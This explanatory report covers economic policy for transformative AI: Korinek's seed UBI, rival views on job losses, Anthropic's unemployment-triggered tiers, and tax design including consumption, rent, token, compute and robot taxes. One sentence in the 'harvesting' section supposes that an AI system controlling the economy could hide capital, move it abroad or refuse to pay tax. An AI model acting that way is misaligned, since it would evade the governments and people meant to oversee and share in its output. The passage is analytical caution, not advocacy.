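The model also calculates GDP without accounting for whether people can afford to buy what the economy produces, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to other people losing their jobs too.

Korinek prefers government spending and tax changes to interest-rate cuts in such a slump. AI investment in chips and data centers raises the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, while anxious workers lower it by saving more. If a central bank cuts rates to help displaced office workers, it also makes borrowing cheaper for the companies behind the boom. A transfer can go directly to the people who have stopped spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, are more hopeful about central banks and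 find that lower rates can turn an AI slump into a boom. But they find that AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment, and that rates may later reach zero, leaving little room for further cuts.

Korinek also sees income support as a way to protect democracy. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy by giving elites more influence and feeding corruption, populism and discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality. Sudden, widespread job losses could speed up this loop, which strengthens the case for setting up payments early, while workers still have economic and political leverage. But a legislature that no longer answers to ordinary citizens could repeal the seed UBI's automatic increases. Bell and Korinek therefore propose strengthening unions, reforming campaign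 finance and giving citizens a direct say over parts of public budgets.

Korinek considers distribution between countries the most severe challenge. AI companies and the countries that host them may collect most of the gains, while people elsewhere lose wages and have no claim on the revenue. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying $100 a year to each of the world's 7.9 billion people would cost $790 billion, about what the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No institution above the national level can raise significant revenue. A worldwide payment would also need fraud-resistant registers and a way to reach people under autocratic governments. In the meantime, Korinek and Juelfs suggest philanthropy and development aid, which both depend on the goodwill of those who gain from AI.

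### The case for expecting manageable job losses

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, took part in the same Senate forum and disagreed with much of what he heard. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, he argues that job losses from AI are likely to be "very manageable." He reasons that higher productivity lowers costs, which raises wages and reduces prices, so people buy more and companies hire more. He notes that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity growth from automation peaked. He also dismisses the idea that AGI could arrive within five years.

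Another participant, Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, expected AI to change what workers do without raising unemployment. Strain (2023) observed that unemployment had shown no upward trend over five decades that brought personal computers, the internet and industrial robots. About 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

Korinek replies that every new job so far has combined existing human abilities in a new way, so once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too. Atkinson and Strain have good evidence about the historical scenario, but it cannot settle whether that scenario will continue, because no earlier technology came close to matching the whole range of human skills. If Atkinson and Strain are right, a seed UBI would do little harm because it would stay small.

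Strain's other objection would apply even if Korinek were right about AGI. Strain thinks policy should start from the principle that "Work is good" and should encourage people to take part in economic life. A UBI allows people to work but does nothing to help them find a job. Anthropic has also written that there is "dignity in work" and that financial support is necessary but not sufficient. Korinek and Juelfs take the value of work seriously but leave individuals to judge how much it matters to them, which will not satisfy someone who believes society should defend work as a norm.

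Labor market evidence as of 2026 does not yet show which side is right. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the overall labor market as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages as mixed. Young workers may be feeling the effects first. Research cited by Anthropic finds weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Effects would be small at this stage under any of the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues start their model in mid-2026 with AI able to affect about 14% of tasks and in use for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

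### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic published its *Economic Policy Framework*, which cites Korinek's work with Suh, Stiglitz and Lockwood. The framework ties its recommendations mainly to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026).

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with high job turnover | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them into new roles |
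| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, payments to people who have exhausted it, rules to slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement with a common minimum; UBI and new taxes as options to study |

Korinek wants a universal cash payment in place from the start, even if it is tiny, whereas Anthropic would begin with capital accounts because they need decades to grow. Anthropic leaves UBI to the highest tier, where it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." It says it is willing to pay its fair share of the cost but names no amount.

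The triggers also differ. Unemployment figures come out every month and most people understand them, but they can miss a collapse in pay. Korinek and colleagues tested a version of the extreme scenario in which wages adjust immediately. Wages in cognitive occupations fall by 42%, but overall unemployment is only 3.1%, too low to trigger even Tier 1. The labor share still drops to about 45%, so the invented shift rule would pay more than $800 a month. But in an ordinary recession, unemployment would be the more reliable signal.

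Anthropic recognizes the problem and recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share. It does not specify how far these measures would have to move to trigger a response, or which historical peak marks the start of Tier 3. The 11.9% unemployment in the main version of the extreme scenario would exceed the annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, but not the peak of the Great Depression.

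## Taxes for an economy that needs less labor

Supporting incomes on a large scale would take a lot of revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they work out what could replace that revenue in each of two stages. In the first, labor earns less but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems both produce and use most output, for example by building more data centers and power plants. That would leave few wages or household purchases to tax.

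### The limit on labor taxes

A higher tax on wages brings in more from each hour of work but gives people a reason to work less, so beyond some rate total revenue falls. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a labor tax could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share of income, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε is the elasticity of labor supply. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in after-tax wages reduces the amount people work by about 0.5%. With that value, the maximum is 50% of output when the capital share is one third, but about 18% when the capital share is 80%. As the capital share approaches 100%, the maximum approaches zero.

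Reaching these limits would take labor tax rates of 75% and 91%, which no government is likely to try. U.S. federal, state, and local taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. At a capital share of 80%, even the highest labor tax could not fund U.S. government at its current size.

However, revenue can fall as a share of output without falling in dollars. In Korinek and his colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, total labor income barely changes, so a 25% tax on it would raise about as many dollars as it would without AI, although that revenue would be 11.3% of GDP instead of 15%. Korinek and Lockwood accept this but reply that governments also care about relative inequality, which would give them a reason to look for other revenue. Their case for doing so is stronger if the government has to compensate millions of displaced workers than if it only wants to maintain today's services.

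### Taxing consumption

The main replacement Korinek and Lockwood propose is a tax on consumption. Because Americans consume about two-thirds of GDP, a 37.5% tax added to the price of everything they buy would replace all current U.S. tax revenue. This rough estimate assumes that people keep buying as much as before and pay the tax on all of it. If a quarter of consumption escaped the tax, the rate would have to be 50%.

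A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ / (1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time tax at that same rate on existing wealth. For a 37.5% consumption tax, the equivalent rate is 27.3%. A consumption tax therefore discourages work as much as the equivalent wage tax does, but it also collects from people who live off their wealth. Revenue from wealth becomes more important as wages shrink. However, retirees who already paid income tax on their savings would be taxed again when they spend them.

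Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption to taxing the normal return to capital, which is the minimum return investors need to invest. Suppose that return is 5% a year and the government takes 40% of it, leaving 3%. Over 30 years, $100 of savings grows to $243 instead of $432. The tax takes 44% of what the saver could have spent and nothing from someone who spends the $100 at once. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share from both, so it does not discourage saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a tax on the normal return with a consumption tax can leave everyone better off.

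That result assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely and that each person's productivity stays the same over time. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that economists disagree, and cite Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood would accept such a tax if governments could not raise consumption taxes far enough. A small tax on capital income redistributes money immediately and at first reduces saving only slightly.

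Critics usually object that consumption taxes are regressive, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government could tax each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. It could also return the revenue in equal payments to everyone. If a 10% tax financed a payment of $5,000 per person, someone who spent $30,000 a year would gain $2,000 and someone who spent $200,000 would lose $15,000. But the 37.5% rate only replaces existing revenue, so any new payment would require a higher rate. Even a progressive consumption tax would collect little from a billionaire who reinvests nearly everything, and that person's wealth and influence would keep growing.

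High rates also encourage people to evade the tax or to do things themselves instead of paying for them. The resulting economic damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate about quadruples the damage. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax some goods more heavily than others. Digital services, for example, are easy to monitor and could be taxed at a higher rate than goods often sold on the black market. Most economists now prefer nearly uniform rates because they are simpler and because the effect of taxes on work already limits how high rates can go. If work mattered less to the economy, that limit would weaken, and varying the rates could be worth the added complexity.

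*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also supports consumption taxes during the transition, and adds that their revenue appears to fall less than income tax revenue in a downturn.

### Taxing rents

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to tax economic rents heavily, because rents are returns above the minimum an investor would have accepted. If a company would have built a data center for an 8% return and earns 30%, taxing the extra 22 percentage points does not change its decision to build. Possible sources of rent include unimproved land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits in AI.

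A cash-flow tax is one way to tax rents. It lets companies deduct an investment in full right away but does not let them deduct interest. At a rate of 30%, a company that invests $100 saves $30 in tax. If the investment earns a normal return of 8% and pays back $108 a year later, the government collects $32.40, which is its $30 plus the same 8%. The company has in effect paid no tax on its normal return. If the investment pays back $150, the government collects $45, which includes a share of the rent.

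For the tax to work this way, the government must treat losses like gains, so it must pay companies that lose money. During an AI investment boom, some of the first payments could go from the Treasury to AI companies.

Rents are also hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail and the tenth pays back $1,080. The investors have earned 8% overall, but the one success looks like a windfall. A heavy tax on that gain would make the ten investments unprofitable overall. Korinek and Lockwood recognize this problem but have no reliable way to solve it, so rents are a less certain source of revenue than their theory implies.

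### Which AI taxes, and when

Korinek and Lockwood sort the taxes that others have proposed for AI by whether they fall on consumption or capital. A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, and "compute" means computing power.

| Tax | What it would fall on | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images or other output that consumers buy | Stage one |
| Digital services tax | Consumer subscriptions and other purchases | Stage one |
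| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Stage one |
| Compute tax | Chips and other computing hardware | Mainly stage two |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly stage two |

In stage one, a family that uses a chatbot to plan a vacation would pay the token tax, but a factory that uses the same model to schedule production would not. If the factory paid, the tax would become part of its costs, and later sales taxes would be charged on top of it. A value-added tax (VAT) already avoids this by letting businesses reclaim what they pay. The bill would be harder to divide for a freelancer who uses one subscription for both work and leisure.

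Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a token tax bill before Congress would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting businesses from such a tax, which would greatly reduce its revenue if businesses buy most tokens.

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) judges taxes by more than their revenue and effect on investment. He argues that taxes can also make data centers pay for the costs they impose on nearby communities, discourage layoffs and limit corporate power. A data center tax that covers the cost of pollution could make sense even in stage one, since Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing harm done to others.

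### Public ownership as preparation

Korinek and Lockwood recommend three ways to spread ownership or profits before labor income collapses. A sovereign wealth fund would invest public money in AI companies and other businesses. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Universal basic capital would give individuals their own stakes. All three work as insurance, because they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy.

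A windfall clause is the weakest of the three as public policy because it is voluntary, and each company would choose its own rate and profit threshold. A company that promised 10% of its annual profits above $100 billion would owe $5 billion on profits of $150 billion and nothing on profits of $99 billion.

A sovereign wealth fund would give the government more control, but Dynan and colleagues show that it would involve many decisions. If the government borrowed to buy shares, it would be making a leveraged bet on the stock market. If the fund bought only listed shares, it could miss gains that AI companies make while they are still private. An active fund could push companies toward social goals, but officials could also use it to help their friends.

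In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable into a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs. In theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth is very efficient, because nobody can undo an investment already made. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless consider such taxes impractical, because owners would call them expropriation and investors would expect the government to impose another.

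### Harvesting the AI economy

In stage two, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital and decides how to use it. The entity spends some of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live on what the government collects from the entity. The government's problem resembles harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less to take later.

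Let τ be the tax rate and β the human discount factor, which measures how much people value satisfaction next year compared with this year. The AI entity's capital grows in proportion to 1 − τ each year, and people receive a share τ of what it has left after its own spending. Korinek and Lockwood assume logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. Leaving out the terms that taxes do not affect, the government then maximizes

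ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year. The second is the cost of slower growth, which accumulates over time. The two balance at

τ = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4%. A more patient society with a β of 0.99 would take only 1%.

The 4% tax takes much more than 4% of the profit because it applies to all the capital. Suppose the AI entity starts the year with 100 units of capital and has 120 after its own spending. The tax takes 4.8 units, almost a quarter of the 20-unit gain, and leaves 115.2 to grow. In a variant where people are less willing to wait for higher consumption, the best rate is about 11%. At that rate people receive 12.7 units in the first year, but the economy grows more slowly, and after about 14 years they would receive less than under the 4% tax.

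The result depends on strong assumptions. The AI entity owns everything, so there are no human investors whose saving the tax could discourage. Its own welfare does not count, and the best tax would be lower if it did. The result also assumes that the entity pays the tax and does not change its spending habits in response. An AI system that controlled the whole economy might be able to hide its capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay, and the formula does not cover how to prevent this.

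Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate tax systems could be a starting point, since they already tax nonhuman entities. The rules would have to change, because deductions for depreciation and interest now roughly exempt the normal return, which a harvesting tax would need to cover. They also apply their result to a nonprofit that runs an AI system for humanity's benefit. The nonprofit would spend 4% of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest, without any tax.

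### Steering and the robot tax

A tax can also change which technologies companies develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering innovation toward technologies that raise demand for workers is more useful when the safety net is inefficient. Taxes and benefits have costs, so preventing some of workers' losses can be better than compensating for them afterward. If redistribution had no costs, governments could let companies choose the most productive technology and then compensate workers.

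The 2025 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper models a robot tax, assuming that robots and workers are perfect substitutes. The table applies such a tax to the invented AGI economy, where adding 300 machines to 100 workers and 100 units of traditional capital halved the wage to 0.25. Renting a robot costs 0.25, so the wage cannot rise above that unless the government taxes robots.

| Tax per robot | Robots | Total wages | Income of capital owners | Tax revenue | Total income |
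|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 178 | 30 | 83.3 | 8.9 | 122.2 |
| 0.10 | 104 | 35 | 71.4 | 10.4 | 116.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

If workers also receive the revenue, the tax of 0.05 costs the economy 20 cents for each dollar they gain. The cost rises to 40 cents at a tax of 0.10 and to a dollar at 0.25. A small robot tax is therefore worthwhile if other ways of helping workers waste more than 20 cents per dollar.

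Steering becomes less useful when machines are very cheap. If renting a robot cost only 0.05, total income without a tax would be 505, of which workers would earn 5. Bringing their wages back to 50 would mean giving up robots and reducing total income to 100. Transferring 9% of capital owners' income to workers would also raise workers' income to 50. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering grow as technology devalues labor, then decline beyond a critical point, after which governments should rely more on redistribution and focus innovation policy on human well-being instead of labor productivity.

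This helps explain why Korinek seems to support robot taxes in one paper and oppose them in another. A robot tax meant to steer technology succeeds when companies use fewer robots, and it works best early, while human labor is still valuable. If the tax is meant to raise revenue, it works only if companies keep using robots, and Korinek and Lockwood would reserve it mainly for stage two, when AI systems own the capital. In his June 2026 keynote, Korinek listed raising revenue and steering technology as separate reasons for taxation.

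The two papers still differ on what to do now. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution and recommend leaving AI equipment untaxed in the short term. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek is more open to targeted taxes on technology that only replaces workers. He also suggests lower taxes on labor, a say for workers in company decisions about technology, and public research funding that takes jobs into account. These measures avoid some of the difficulty of defining a robot, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes is a common objection to robot taxes. Under a robot tax, an official would have to decide whether software that lets one accountant do the work of two counts as a robot.

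*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits leaves a company's incentive to automate unchanged. If replacing a worker raises profit from $100 to $110, a 30% tax reduces these amounts to $70 and $77, so the company still earns more by replacing the worker. A charge of $15 per replacement would make keeping the worker more profitable.

### The federal budget and the AI companies' plans

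Dynan and colleagues start from the current U.S. tax system and estimate how AI would affect federal debt over 30 years. Without extra growth from AI, debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, everyone's income rises in proportion, and debt is 39 percentage points lower than this. In the most disruptive scenario, AI adds a full percentage point, but all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is then 49 points lower, compared with 94 points if wealthy people received the same gains partly as wages.

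The difference comes from tax rates. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income, but 25.9% if the income came from the usual mix of wages and capital. Their results support Korinek and Lockwood's concern about a tax system that relies on taxing labor, but also show that AI could improve the budget even if workers gained nothing.

That improvement may not last. In the mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. But Congress has tended to let much of federal spending keep pace with GDP.

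Dynan and colleagues consider consumption taxes, higher taxes on capital income, wealth taxes and public ownership. They warn that capital can move abroad, so a country that raised capital taxes on its own would collect less and lose more investment than if other countries raised theirs too. Consumption taxes are less exposed to this problem because customers in Ohio still pay the tax if a company moves its data center overseas. Korinek and Lockwood call for international coordination because AI services cross borders easily. To prepare for several possible futures, Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could begin modest public purchases of shares now, or have them start automatically if capital's share of income passes a set level.

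AI companies have made proposals that differ more from Korinek and Lockwood's. In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes charges on the use of automated workers, a shift from taxing wages toward taxing investment returns and corporate profits, and a public wealth fund, according to *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026). The fund fits Korinek and Lockwood's advice. A charge on automated workers would conflict with their plan for stage one, though it could make sense as a way to steer technological progress. A tax on investment returns would fall partly on the normal return they want to protect.

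According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed in June that governments fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also favored tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, a form of steering. A capital gains tax would fall on some rents, but also on normal returns and rewards for risk. In the near term, Korinek and Lockwood's tax plan is gentler on AI companies than either proposal, because it would leave their chips and data centers untaxed and instead tax consumers' purchases of their services.
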